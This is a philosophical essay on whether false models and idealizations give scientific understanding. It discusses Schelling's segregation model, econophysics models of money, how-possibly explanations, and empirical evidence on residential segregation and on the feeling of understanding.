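Ross's strategy depends on being able to separate the true beliefs that a model gives people from the false ones. One of his examples is a model of crows in British Columbia that drop whelks on rocks to break the shells. The model explains why the crows choose large whelks and drop them from about five metres: these choices balance the energy they spend against the chance of a meal. It calculates their energy use as if all flight were horizontal. Ross thinks that a reader who overlooked this false assumption would still understand the crows.

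Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, objects that we can sort beliefs in this way only if we agree on which parts of an explanation are idealized, and he says that researchers in cognitive science don't agree. Many explain perception by saying that the brain represents degrees of belief and updates them by the rules of probability. Most would accept that using these rules involves some idealization, but philosophers disagree about whether the brain really contains such representations or whether talk of representations is itself an idealization.

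Taylor concludes that, for now, an explanation in cognitive science gives understanding if and only if people rationally accept it, whether or not it is true. People accept an explanation when they commit themselves to research that uses it, for purposes such as prediction or control. They don't have to like it or believe it. He calls this view *afactivism* and limits it to fields in which researchers disagree about what is idealized.

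The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. If nobody can tell which parts of an explanation are true, it may follow that nobody can tell how well they understand the mind, but not that truth makes no difference to that understanding. Taylor replies that he recommends his view only until researchers agree, but this is a reason to suspend judgement about truth, not to define understanding without it.

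Whether accepting a theory serves a purpose can also depend on the theory's accuracy. If astrologers accept astrology in order to predict people's characters, their acceptance serves that purpose only if the predictions come true. Taylor could exclude astrology on this ground, though he would then be relying on facts about people and planets. His view would allow a mechanism that is wrong to give understanding while researchers still rationally accept it. It wouldn't help anyone defend Gamow's holes today, because biologists no longer accept them.

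### Where the two sides disagree

Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, finds four separate claims in Elgin's work:

1. Most of the propositions that make up a person's understanding need not be true.
2. She may know that some of the central ones are false.
3. Their being false need not be a defect.
4. Replacing some of them with anything more accurate would leave her understanding less.

The dispute over the second and third claims is largely verbal. Everyone agrees that scientists knowingly use false assumptions and that this is often good practice. As Potochnik points out, everyone also demands some accuracy. Suppose a physicist uses PV = nRT to explain why halving the volume of a thin gas doubled its pressure. In Potochnik's view, the physicist understands the change through a law that isn't strictly true of the gas, and knows that the gas follows the pattern in the law. A factivist would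 say that the physicist's understanding consists of what she knows. They agree about what the physicist believes and can predict, but differ over what to call "understanding". Potochnik even allows that Khalifa might count her as a kind of factivist, and doesn't mind which label she gets.

The fourth claim is substantive, because it affects what scientists should teach and look for. As Potochnik reads Khalifa, an explanation always improves when it becomes more accurate about the factors that made a difference. She denies this, because the extra accuracy may hide the pattern someone needs to see. Researchers could test this in part by teaching some students the simple gas law and others the virial expansion, then asking both groups about gases they hadn't studied. Potochnik is probably right about beginners, but less clearly right about experts, who can see the simple pattern by setting the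 expansion's later terms to zero.

Elgin doesn't want the case for idealization to rest on human limits. She compares models with calculus, which extended what physicists could work out and which nobody regards as a crutch. But using calculus doesn't in itself require describing the world falsely, so the comparison doesn't show that a model's falsehoods are what make it powerful.

### Do these arguments cover a wrong mechanism?

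Most of them don't. The people who use the infinite population and the thin neck of water know that these are idealizations. Elgin also praises the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, because they apply to cheetahs and gazelles as well as to starfish and molluscs, however the animals breed. Strevens considers the equations incomplete for the same reason, but because they leave out the mechanism, they can't misdescribe it.

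Her example from James Clerk Maxwell comes closer. In 1861 and 1862 he described the electromagnetic field as a medium full of spinning vortices, with small idle wheels between them. Elgin calls these elements fictional, and Maxwell did say he wasn't proposing that the wheels exist in nature. But he took the vortices more seriously, and they don't exist either. From the elasticity of this medium he calculated that waves should cross it at about 310,700 kilometres per second, within 1.5% of a measured value for the speed of light, and he concluded that light is a wave in the same medium. So a wrong mechanism, which he partly believed, led him to the connection between light and electromagnetism. In 1865 he restated the relations between electric and magnetic quantities without the vortices, and those relations are what lasted.

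A refuted mechanism can also be reused as an idealization. Physicists no longer think that electrons follow fixed orbits in atoms, but some use such orbits to explain how atoms in a strong magnetic field absorb light. The absorption rises and falls in a pattern that matches the time an electron would take to travel out on a loop and come back. Potochnik accepts this use of the orbits because the physicists know that electrons do not follow them, but rejects the orbits as an account of how electrons move within atoms.

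Gamow's holes fail by the same standard, since he proposed that they might really put amino acids in order. A teacher who knows that they don't could still use them to show that the order of the bases controls the order of the amino acids. But she could teach that just as easily with transfer RNA, and her students would also get the right answer about what happens when a gene loses a base.

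## The view that toy models show how something could happen

Factivists and non-factivists mostly disagree about whether a false model can help someone understand what actually happens. Reutlinger and colleagues side with the factivists on that question, but they recognize another kind of understanding, for which a model only has to show how the phenomenon could happen. They start from Strevens's view that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it, and they replace it with a definition in two clauses. An expert in a discipline understands a phenomenon through a model if at least one of these is true:

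- The model provides a how-actually explanation of the phenomenon, and the expert grasps the model. This is *how-actually understanding*.
- The model provides a how-possibly explanation of the phenomenon, and the expert grasps the model. This is *how-possibly understanding*.

They leave it to cognitive scientists to find out what grasping is. It may sometimes mean picturing how the model behaves and sometimes, as de Regt and Dieks suggest, seeing its consequences without calculation. Both clauses require grasping, so a computer simulation that nobody can follow gives neither kind of understanding, however accurate it is.

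### Models inside a theory

Reutlinger and colleagues call a toy model *embedded* if it belongs to a well-confirmed general theory, whose laws hold in the model. A model of the Sun with a single planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. The theory provides the laws of motion, and the modeller adds the particular bodies and forces. A toy model not based on such a theory is *autonomous*. Some models fall in between. For example, physicists sometimes picture a proton as a bag in which quarks move freely. The theory of quarks inspired this picture, but the bag isn't a model of that theory, and Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding it gives.

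They argue that an embedded model gives how-actually understanding if the theory provides a way to interpret and justify the model's false assumptions, and if the explanation is true or approximately true on that interpretation. For the planet they rely on the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who thought an idealization acceptable if it makes the calculation manageable and scientists can later remove it. Astronomers can remove this one using Newton's theory, because Jupiter's pull follows the same law as the Sun's. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used the theory in reverse, working out where an unknown planet would have to be to make Uranus stray from its calculated path. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

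Embedding a model in a confirmed theory isn't enough by itself. Newton's gas of motionless particles obeys his laws of motion, so it is embedded in the same theory as the model of the planet, but no interpretation makes its description of the pushes between particles even approximately true. A confirmed theory helps people correct for what they left out of a model, but it doesn't guarantee that the forces they included are real.

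### Schelling's segregation model

The best-known autonomous toy model is the one the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971 to show how a city could become racially segregated. Agents of two colours start in random positions on a grid with some empty squares. An agent moves to a nearby empty square if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour.

A square away from the edge has eight neighbouring squares. If all eight are occupied, an agent with two neighbours of its own colour (25%) moves, while an agent with three (37.5%) stays, even though the other colour outnumbers its own by five to three. These agents are quite tolerant. If the two colours are equally common and placed at random, only about one in seven agents with eight neighbours (37 out of 256) will start with two or fewer of their own colour.

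The grid becomes segregated because each move affects other agents. Suppose an agent has three neighbours of its own colour out of eight, and one of the three leaves. It now has two out of seven, or 29%, so it moves too, which may cause others of its colour to move. Wherever it settles, it raises the share of like neighbours for agents of its colour nearby, making them less likely to leave. Mixed areas therefore tend to break up, while areas of one colour last. In typical runs with this rule, agents start with about half their neighbours like them and end with around 70%, which is more than any agent needs in order to stay.

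Reutlinger and colleagues add that this can happen even if the agents would prefer an integrated city. That is true, but only because the agents never act on such a preference. The rule makes them leave when they have too few neighbours of their own kind, but not when they have too many.

As a description of Chicago in the 1960s, the model contains a long list of falsehoods:

- Everyone knows the colour of all their neighbours.
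- Anyone who is dissatisfied can move, whatever the rent and whoever the landlord.
- Income and education make no difference to where people live.
- The population was randomly mixed to begin with.
- People differ only in colour and position, and all follow the same rule.

No confirmed theory of cities stands behind the model either, as Newton's theory stands behind the planet.

### An economy modelled as a gas

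Their other example comes from econophysics, which applies the methods of physics to economies. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, treated people exchanging money like molecules exchanging energy when they collide. Philosophers usually discuss a version with a very simple rule. As Thébault, Bradley and Reutlinger (2018) describe it in *Modelling Inequality*, two people bump into each other and drop all their cash, then each picks up a random share and walks on.

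In symbols, agents with amounts m₁ and m₂ pool their money, and the computer picks a random fraction ε between 0 and 1. Afterwards they have

ε(m₁ + m₂) and (1 − ε)(m₁ + m₂).

If they start with 10 and 30 and ε is 0.7, they end with 28 and 12. The total is still 40. The computer then picks another pair at random and repeats this many times.

Whatever the agents start with, the amounts settle into an exponential distribution:

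P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T),

where T is the average amount of money per agent. To see why it is stable, take two agents at random from a population that already has this distribution. The probability that they have m₁ and m₂ is proportional to e^(−m₁/T) × e^(−m₂/T), which equals e^(−(m₁+m₂)/T) and so depends only on their total. If they have 40 between them, every way of dividing the 40 is equally likely. The exchange rule also makes every division equally likely, so the exchange leaves the distribution as it was.

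The result is very unequal, even though the rule favours nobody and everyone may have started with the same amount. If the average is 20, only 37% of the agents have more than 20, and half have less than about 14. The richest tenth own a third of the money.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko found the same curve with several other rules, for instance when the loser of each exchange paid a small fixed sum, and even when they added firms that borrowed, hired workers and sold goods. But the curve changes if the loser always pays a third of his money, or if people hold back some of their money as savings.

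Reutlinger and colleagues want the model to explain the distribution of incomes. In many countries this distribution is roughly exponential for most people, though some economists prefer a different curve, and it has a *power-law tail* for the rich, meaning that very high incomes are much more common than in an exponential distribution. They write that the model captures this pattern, but Thébault and colleagues, who include Reutlinger, write that the simple version captures only the exponential part. Thébault and colleagues must be right, because in an exponential distribution the share of people with more than 20 times the average income is e⁻²⁰, which is less than one person in a population of 300 million.

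Another problem is that m in the original paper is the money a person has at a given moment, while income is what a person receives over a period. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko themselves warned against confusing money with wealth, and economists have complained that such models confuse transactions with income. So it isn't obvious that the model shows how a distribution of incomes could arise, even in an imaginary economy. Schelling's grid is a better example of a how-possibly explanation because it does produce what it is meant to explain.

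### Why the usual justifications fail

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that these two models, unlike the planet model, do not give how-actually understanding. They consider three ways of justifying idealizations and argue that none works for these two.

McMullin's method of removing the idealizations step by step needs a theory to guide it, and modellers have nothing comparable to the law of gravity for adding rents to Schelling's grid. They can still adjust an autonomous model until it fits the data, but then it may stop being simple. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, whose ages, marital status and work histories came from records of real people. Reutlinger and colleagues think that nobody could grasp it, so it fails their definition for the opposite reason. They are probably right, but the model is hard to grasp because its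 agents differ in so many ways that matter, not because there are so many of them. The ideal gas model is easy to grasp, even though a litre of air has more than 10²² molecules.

Strevens reads an idealization as the claim that a factor makes no difference. This would be a bold claim about income and segregation, and it would need evidence. For the model of money it is false, since letting people save changes the shape of the distribution. In comparing the model with gases, Thébault and colleagues point out that physicists can ignore collisions between three molecules because these are rare in a thin gas, but an economy has no density that would make three-way deals rare. Energy is also conserved by a law of physics, whereas banks create money. Defenders of the model reply that the money supply hardly changes between exchanges. Thébault and colleagues answer that it also has to stay nearly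 constant until the distribution settles, and they leave open whether it does.

The remaining method is to read the model as a true description of a *disposition*, meaning what a system would do if nothing interfered. A planet is disposed to move in an ellipse, and we can infer something about its real path from this because forces add up in a known way. Someone could similarly say that city dwellers are disposed to sort themselves by colour when rent, income and ignorance don't interfere. But we know of no law for how a mild preference combines with high rents, so we can't infer what happens in Chicago from the disposition alone. The residents would also need to have the preference, which the model assumes without showing.

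Reutlinger and colleagues conclude from this only that some autonomous toy models don't give how-actually understanding. They allow that others might, and they accept that a better theory of idealization could change the verdict on these two models.

### What how-possibly understanding is for

De Regt and Dieks dismiss this kind of understanding as "mere intelligibility" and compare it with astrology. Reutlinger and colleagues reply that scientists use such understanding in three ways.

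One use is to refute claims of necessity. If someone says that segregation can only result from racism, Schelling's grid is a counterexample, even if it isn't true of any real city. This seems to me the strongest of the three uses, but its success depends on what the person meant by "can only". If the claim was about what is logically possible, it was never plausible, since a computer could assign houses by colour for no reason. If it was about human cities, the counterexample works only if a city of people roughly like Schelling's agents is humanly possible. People could easily have the agents' mild preference but not their unlimited freedom to move, so a defender of the counterexample has to show that segregation would still appear if moving were difficult.

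Toy models can also guide people to better models. The model of money led to one in which each agent saves a fixed but different fraction of its money. If the earlier agents with 10 and 30 save half and nine tenths, they keep 5 and 27 and put the remaining 8 into the pool. If ε is 0.7, they take out 5.6 and 2.4 and end with 10.6 and 29.4, instead of the 28 and 12 they would have without saving. Heavy savers risk only a small fraction of their money in each exchange, so some of them can build up and keep large fortunes. These agents produce the power-law tail that the simpler model lacks.

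But scientists can also learn from a model that turns out to be impossible. Watson and Orgel's failed search for holes in RNA came shortly before Crick proposed his adaptors. So the fact that a model led to a better one is not good evidence that it gave anyone understanding, even of how something could happen.

Finally, toy models are useful in teaching. A student who has worked out the orbit of one planet is ready for harder problems in the same theory. An autonomous model isn't part of a larger theory that students could go on to learn, but students who can calculate with it can use it to look for counterexamples or build something better.

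*Talk about toy models* argues that a toy model can serve an important purpose without representing anything. Its example is the Kac ring, a circle of black and white balls with marks on some of the gaps between them. At each step every ball moves one place round and changes colour if it crosses a mark. If all the balls start white, the ring usually soon looks evenly mixed, like a gas that has spread through a room. Yet after two full turns each ball has crossed every mark twice and is white again. A student learns from this that a system can seem to settle down for good even though its rules guarantee that it will return to its starting state. Reutlinger and colleagues require a toy model to refer to a phenomenon in the world, so they would have to find a target for the ring or deny that it is a toy model.

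### Le Bihan on ways a phenomenon could arise

Why do false models help scientists find better ones? Le Bihan (2017), in *Enlightening falsehoods*, answers that they already give genuine understanding, which she calls *modal understanding*. A person has it if she knows her way around some of the ways in which a phenomenon could arise. Each of these ways is a *dependency structure*, a set of factors and relations between them that would together produce the phenomenon. The person can know her way around at three levels, which Le Bihan illustrates with gases:

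- She knows how a single structure produces the phenomenon, for example how point-like molecules in motion would produce the behaviour of a thin gas.
- She knows how different structures are related. Van der Waals's molecules have energy of motion, like ideal ones, but they also attract each other, and that is why his gas can turn into a liquid.
- She knows what limits apply to every possible structure. By the third law of thermodynamics, the heat needed to warm a substance by one degree must shrink towards zero near absolute zero. For an ideal gas it stays the same, so no real gas can remain ideal at very low temperatures.

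Le Bihan's more striking example comes from quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions, and each experiment has one outcome. In Hugh Everett's, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The two make the same predictions for every experiment ordinary quantum mechanics covers, and at most one of them is true. She holds that a physicist who knows how both work understands quantum phenomena better than one who knows only one of them. John Bell's theorem adds knowledge of the third kind, since it implies that any theory that makes these predictions and gives each experiment a single outcome must allow influences between distant places.

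Strevens would object that this is only understanding of theories. He says historians understand the phlogiston theory well, although its proponents did not understand combustion well. Le Bihan replies that Strevens conflates understanding *the world*, which means knowing what it is actually like, with understanding *the phenomena*, which are how the world appears to us and could have arisen in other ways. She grants that only a correct theory gives understanding of the world, but says that Strevens assumes what he needs to prove if he insists that the same is true of the phenomena.

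Le Bihan goes further than Reutlinger and colleagues and denies that the correct explanation always gives the most understanding of the phenomena. Suppose two theories fit everything that anyone could observe, but only one is true. Experts in each can follow their own theory's workings equally well, and Le Bihan sees no reason to say that the expert in the true theory understands the phenomena better. A factivist will answer that the expert in the false theory is wrong about why the phenomena occur, and for most people, being right about that is a large part of understanding them.

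Few wrong mechanisms fit everything that people could observe, and neither phlogiston nor Gamow's holes did. Le Bihan also says that a structure gives more understanding if it accounts for more of the phenomena. By that rule, transfer RNA gives more understanding than the holes, and she can say so without mentioning truth. She uses the same rule to answer the worry that her view lets anything count as giving understanding. Creationism, she says, accounts for very little and therefore gives very little understanding.

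Factivists can accept much of this, because claims about possibilities are themselves true or false. Someone who knows that mild preferences would segregate Schelling's grid knows a fact. Rice, who requires truth, also holds that understanding comes from grasping true information about what is possible. Le Bihan herself later moved closer to the factivists in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*.

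Her account counts too much as possible, because it includes worlds whose molecules behave differently from ours, such as worlds in which every gas is ideal. By that standard, Gamow's holes show how proteins could get their order even if no real DNA or RNA could have holes of the right shape, because some imaginary chemistry would allow such holes. A biologist in 1954 wanted to know whether molecules that obey the known laws of chemistry could produce that order.

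## When a possible mechanism tells us about the actual system

Gamow could never have found out by counting diamonds whether DNA or RNA has holes of the right shape, because that depends on chemistry. Schelling's segregation model has a similar limit. Its agents move when too few of their neighbours share their colour, and the grid becomes segregated. Someone who says that this "explains" segregation could be making any of three claims:

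1. The model's rules yield the pattern. Agents who follow them on a grid end up segregated.
2. The mechanism is possible in our world. People could have such preferences and act on them in a real city, and the city would then become segregated.
3. The mechanism operates in this case. It is at least part of the reason why Chicago is segregated.

The first claim needs only a proof or enough runs of the simulation. The second needs facts about people and housing, for example that some people have such a preference and can afford to move. The third needs evidence that Chicago residents have the preference and act on it, and that the city's segregation depends on their doing so.

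The economist Robert Sugden thinks we can sometimes go straight from the first claim to the third. According to *Understanding With Models* (Verreault-Julien 2019), he reasons that if a cause produces a pattern in the model, and both occur in the world, we have some reason to believe that the cause produces the pattern there too. Sugden thinks this reason is stronger if the model describes a world that could be real. But its strength also depends on what else could produce the pattern. Landlords who refuse black tenants would also produce a segregated city, so finding mild preferences in a segregated city does little to show whether the preferences or the landlords caused the segregation.

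### Learning that something isn't necessary

In *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, Grüne-Yanoff defends a more modest inference. He says people learn from a model if it justifies a change in their confidence in some hypothesis about the world. Many people once believed that segregation required racist preferences. Schelling's counterexample gave them a reason to be less confident, and Schelling supported it with examples of people who avoid being in the minority in restaurants, clubs and classrooms.

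Biologists learned something similar from the Hawk–Dove model of fights between animals. It showed that holding back in a fight can benefit the individual, so they didn't need to explain restraint by the good of the species, as many had. In the model, two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight until one is injured and loses C, while doves give way to hawks and share with other doves. On average a hawk gets (V − C)/2 against a hawk and V against a dove, and a dove gets nothing against a hawk and V/2 against a dove. If V is 2 and C is 10, both strategies average 0.8 per meeting when 20% of the animals are hawks. When doves make up less than 80% of the animals, they do better than hawks.

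Grüne-Yanoff also gives an example of learning from a model's failure. Robert Axtell and colleagues simulated a Native American settlement in a valley in the south-western United States, using data on its soil and weather. Households in the simulation had children, split up or left depending on their harvests. No version of these rules reproduced the final, complete abandonment of the valley. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that we should be more confident that harvests alone didn't drive everyone out and that something social or cultural drew them elsewhere. How much more confident we should be depends on how thoroughly the modellers searched for rules, since they could have missed one about harvests that reproduces the abandonment.

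Fumagalli (2015), in *No Learning from Minimal Models*, rejects this line of argument. A *minimal model* doesn't resemble its target or rely on accepted regularities. Fumagalli objects that defenders of minimal models never say which of the models' properties are supposed to let us learn about the world. He argues that we can't learn about a real target from such a model unless we add information or assumptions about that target.

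Grüne-Yanoff had already accepted much of this two years earlier. He says that we learn from a model together with our background knowledge, and that beings with unlimited reasoning power would not need such models. I think this is the best reply to Fumagalli. A shopper who knows the price of every item in her basket can still learn the total by adding up the prices. Similarly, someone may know that people dislike being in the minority and that they sometimes move house, but not have noticed that these two facts together could segregate a city.

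The reply works only if people actually know the background facts it relies on, and the grid alone can't show whether segregation would still appear if moving were difficult. Fumagalli is right that somebody has to link the model to real cities, but they can do so using what people already knew, without a new test of the model.

### Possible in what sense?

Verreault-Julien makes the second claim more precise. He gives a how-actually explanation the form "p because q", where p is the explanandum and q the explanans, and a how-possibly explanation the form

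◇(p because q),

where ◇ means "it is possible that". A how-possibly explanation is therefore a claim that can be true or false and that needs evidence of its own. We could have good evidence that mild preferences can segregate a city and none that they have ever done so.

The evidence we need depends on the kind of possibility. A solid ball of uranium a kilometre across is logically possible but physically impossible, because a chain reaction would start long before the ball reached that size. A gold ball of the same size is physically possible, even if the universe contains none. Verreault-Julien thinks that scientists usually care about causal possibility, and that a causal how-possibly explanation is true only if both the cause and the effect are causally possible. This condition excludes *just-so stories*, such as Kipling's tale in which the camel gets its hump by saying "Humph!" too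 often. It also excludes Gamow's explanation if no real DNA or RNA could have had suitable holes.

One objection to this account is that many useful models describe impossible things, such as perfectly continuous water. Verreault-Julien replies that the possibility claim is about the world, and the model is only evidence for it. A modeller who represents a city as a chessboard doesn't have to think that a city could be one. This reply makes clear which claim a modeller must support, but he deliberately leaves open how an impossible model can be evidence for a possibility, which is close to what Fumagalli wanted to know.

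In *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation* (2019), Verreault-Julien argues that a how-possibly explanation can give understanding of a phenomenon even if nobody knows whether it explains any actual case. Such an explanation adds to the list of possible causes and lets people answer some questions about what would happen if things were different. He also relies on the judgement of scientists such as William Clark and Mark Fossett, who study segregation and called Schelling's model critical for seeing that preferences matter to understanding ethnic patterns in cities. Verreault-Julien thinks philosophers should be slow to conclude that whole fields are mistaken about this. The benefits he lists are real, but they concern segregation in general. A Chicago resident who wants to know why her district is almost entirely white would learn one possible cause from the model but still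 wouldn't know the actual one.

### Reading the model with a key

The philosopher James Nguyen defends a stronger view, that toy models like Schelling's can be accurate and probably explain what actually happens. He thinks they seem false because people read them too literally, like someone who reads a map without its scale and thinks that two towns are three centimetres apart. A model also needs a key, which turns facts about the model into claims about the target. Nguyen translates "the grid becomes segregated" as the claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour is *susceptible* to segregation, rather than as "Chicago becomes segregated". This claim can be true of Chicago even if something prevents the segregation, just as a smoker is susceptible to lung cancer even if she never gets it.

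Reading Schelling's model as a claim about a disposition makes it easier for the model to be accurate, but harder for it to explain actual segregation. A 2023 reply to Nguyen accepts that mild preferences have a disposition to produce segregation, but denies that segregation in actual cities is a manifestation of that disposition. Suppose someone packs a fragile mug so well that an ordinary knock can't break it, and somebody else then smashes the parcel with enormous force. The mug breaks, but not because it was fragile. On this view, Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation in which the preferences and the segregation are both real, but it is merely possible that the segregation exists because of the preferences.

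The reply supports this with a counterfactual test of whether a city would still be segregated if people's preferences were not mild. It seems that it would, because surveys suggest that many people have much stronger preferences, and discrimination by landlords and agents could also keep a city segregated.

The reply is right that a model can accurately describe a disposition without explaining anything. But the test can miss a cause when another cause would have been enough on its own. If two arsonists each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, the house would have burned down even if only one of them had, but we wouldn't conclude that neither contributed. The question about preferences is also ambiguous, because someone who moves when fewer than 70% of her neighbours are like her will also move when fewer than 30% are. If we replace mild preferences with strong ones, a chain of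 departures can still segregate the city, so the part of Schelling's mechanism in which one person's move triggers another's may still operate even if his threshold is wrong. To find out whether that part matters, we have to ask what would happen if people didn't care about their neighbours' colour at all.

### Varying the false assumptions

Since nobody believes the details of the grid, modellers change them and check whether the result still holds, which is called *robustness analysis*. The biologist Richard Levins, who popularised the idea in the 1960s, summed it up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If square and hexagonal grids both become segregated, the segregation doesn't depend on the cells being square.

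Schelling's result holds under many such changes. Junfu Zhang showed in 2004 that a city can become segregated even if everyone likes an evenly mixed neighbourhood best, as long as they would rather be in the majority than in the minority. In 2012 Ryan Muldoon, Tony Smith and Michael Weisberg made their agents prefer being in the minority. These agents also tended to become segregated if they cared about a wide enough area around them.

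The last result is a success, but if agents with opposite preferences produce the same pattern, the pattern is poor evidence about which preferences people have. Robustness analysis supports the first claim, that certain rules yield segregation, and it can help with the second by showing that the result doesn't depend on some impossible feature of the grid. It can't establish the third claim, and it can't expose an assumption that all the models share, such as the freedom to move, unless somebody thinks of changing it.

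Sometimes a change that looks minor seems to eliminate a model's result. In 2006 the sociologists Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare argued that the segregation in Schelling's model depends on its threshold. His agents are equally content whether 40% or 90% of their neighbours are like them, but are discontented just below the threshold. When Bruch and Mare gave agents preferences that changed smoothly with the mix of neighbours, their simulated city stayed much more integrated. Survey answers suggested that real people also respond smoothly, so Bruch and Mare concluded that preferences about race might not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

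Arnout van de Rijt, David Siegel and Michael Macy corrected this in 2009. They found that smooth preferences can also produce segregation if people respond strongly enough to the mix and chance doesn't play too large a part in where they move.

A much simpler model than theirs shows why strength matters. Imagine two areas of equal size, and equal numbers of red and blue people who repeatedly choose between them. Let x be the share of red people in the first area and of blue people in the second. If the chance of choosing an area rises smoothly with the share of one's own colour there, a standard formula for such choices gives a settled state when

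x = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(2x − 1))),

where β measures how strongly people respond. An even mix, x = ½, always satisfies the equation. But if β is greater than 2, the mix is unstable, because any small surplus of one colour attracts more of that colour than it needs to maintain itself.

| β | How often people choose an area with 60% of their own colour over one with 40% | Largest group's share of each area in the end |
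|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% of the time | 50% |
| 2.5 | 62% of the time | about 86% |
| 4 | 69% of the time | about 98% |

No agent in this model has a threshold, yet the city stays mixed if agents choose the more familiar area 55% of the time and segregates if they choose it 62% of the time. The dispute between Bruch and Mare and their critics was therefore about what the model implies, and modellers could settle it without new data. Finding out whether real people's choices fall on the integrated or the segregated side of the line requires evidence about those people.

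### What people want and what they do

In the Detroit Area Study, interviewers showed white residents cards with drawings of 15 houses, one representing their own, and asked whether they would try to move away as the number of black neighbours increased.

| Black households on the card | Would try to move, 1976 | Would try to move, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 7% | 4% |
| 3 of 15 | 24% | 15% |
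| 5 of 15 | 41% | 29% |
| 8 of 15 | 64% | 53% |

On the last card, six of the other 14 households (43%) are still white. Schelling's agents with a 30% threshold would all stay, but more than half of the white residents said they would try to leave. Most black residents interviewed in 1976 preferred an even mix, which many white residents said they would leave. These answers support the second claim because they show that real people's preferences are at least as strong as the mechanism requires. But they count against the idea that *mild* preferences segregated Detroit. They also record only what residents told an interviewer, not whether anyone moved.

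Clark put preferences from surveys in several American cities into another of Schelling's models, in which people decide whether to stay in a single neighbourhood. He reported in 1991 that the preferences differed in shape from those Schelling had assumed, but that a stable mixed neighbourhood was still unlikely. This result again supports the second claim, and does so better than a run of the original model, because at least the preferences come from real people.

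To test the third claim, researchers have to look at behaviour. The economist Leah Boustan studied northern and western cities between 1940 and 1970, when many black families arrived from the South. Because black families may have chosen cities that white residents were already leaving, she used changes in southern farming to predict how many would arrive in each city. She estimated that each black arrival led to 2.7 white departures. If white residents had left only because the newcomers needed housing, we would expect about one departure per arrival. The result supports a chain of departures, but it doesn't show that Schelling's preference caused it, because some residents may have moved over taxes or schools rather than their neighbours' race.

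David Card, Alexandre Mas and Jesse Rothstein used census data from 1970 to 2000 to look for *tipping points*, shares of minority residents above which the white population suddenly starts to fall compared with similar neighbourhoods. They found them in most cities, usually between 5% and 20%. William Easterly used data from the same decades and found that white residents left mostly white neighbourhoods faster than mixed ones, contrary to a simple tipping model. Even if Card and colleagues are right, their tipping points are far below the 70% that Schelling's agents tolerate.

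Evidence from behaviour also supports the main rival explanation. In a large American study of housing discrimination, pairs of trained testers, one white and one from a minority, asked the same estate agents about the same homes. Peter Christensen and Christopher Timmins reported in 2022 that agents steered minority testers towards neighbourhoods with more crime and pollution and fewer economic opportunities. The testers in each pair were assigned the same income and asked for the same kind of home, so differences in what they wanted can't account for the result. The study shows that a second mechanism operates, but not how much of a city's segregation it causes.

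Differences in wealth seem to explain less than one might expect. Dionissi Aliprantis, Daniel Carroll and Eric Young found that black households with high incomes and high wealth live in neighbourhoods similar in quality to those of white households with low incomes and little wealth. They attribute this to a non-financial factor associated with a neighbourhood's racial make-up. That factor could be a wish to live among black neighbours, as in Schelling's model, or an expectation of hostility elsewhere, which would make other people's racism part of the cause.

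## Whether feeling that one understands is evidence of understanding

Someone who watches Schelling's grid for a minute may feel that she understands why American cities are segregated. Researchers needed decades of surveys, census data and housing audits to learn something about the causes. Her feeling is not a good sign of understanding, because she can have it without looking at any such evidence.

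### Trout's case against the feeling

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that feeling that one understands is poor evidence of understanding. He says people accept an explanation when it "feels right" and then stop looking for a better one. He thinks this feeling is a kind of confidence, and that much of it comes from two biases that psychologists had already measured.

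People can be overconfident about what they know. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about common causes of death in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. Even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, people were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

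The other bias is hindsight. Before President Nixon went to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their estimates. Three to six months after the trip, 84% of them showed the bias, remembering the outcome as more predictable than they had found it beforehand. Scientists also explain things in hindsight, so Trout thinks they are in the same position. He describes a trick that would show this, though he considers it too rude to use generally. You tell a colleague that psychologists have found that each bystander is more likely to help when many others are present. After the colleague explains why this is obvious, you reveal that the experiment found the opposite.

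Trout also argues that people can learn a great deal without the feeling of understanding. In one kind of experiment, people who heard lists of words over several days learned the speakers' voices without noticing, and later recognized the words faster when the same speakers said them.

Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, points out that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that other psychologists have criticized the methods behind the general finding of overconfidence. Trout also says that the feeling isn't even positively correlated with accuracy, but in his own figures the people who gave the highest odds were right more often than those who gave odds of 100 to 1. Their confidence was far too high, but it was still some evidence of accuracy.

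### De Regt's and Grimm's replies

De Regt (2004), in *Making Sense of Understanding*, read Trout as dismissing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous to science. Trout, in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, replied that de Regt had misread him, because he had attacked only counterfeit understanding, not the genuine kind. They agree that the feeling of understanding doesn't justify an explanation, and de Regt instead defends the intelligibility of theories. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum but notes that both identify understanding by abilities, such as answering questions and making predictions.

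Michael Scriven argued against Hempel in 1962 that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, and that teachers test both in examinations (recounted in de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner 2009, *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*). A student who only feels that she understands the kinetic theory of gases will fail. But an examination in a theory tests only whether she understands the theory, so Strevens's historians of phlogiston would pass an examination in phlogiston theory.

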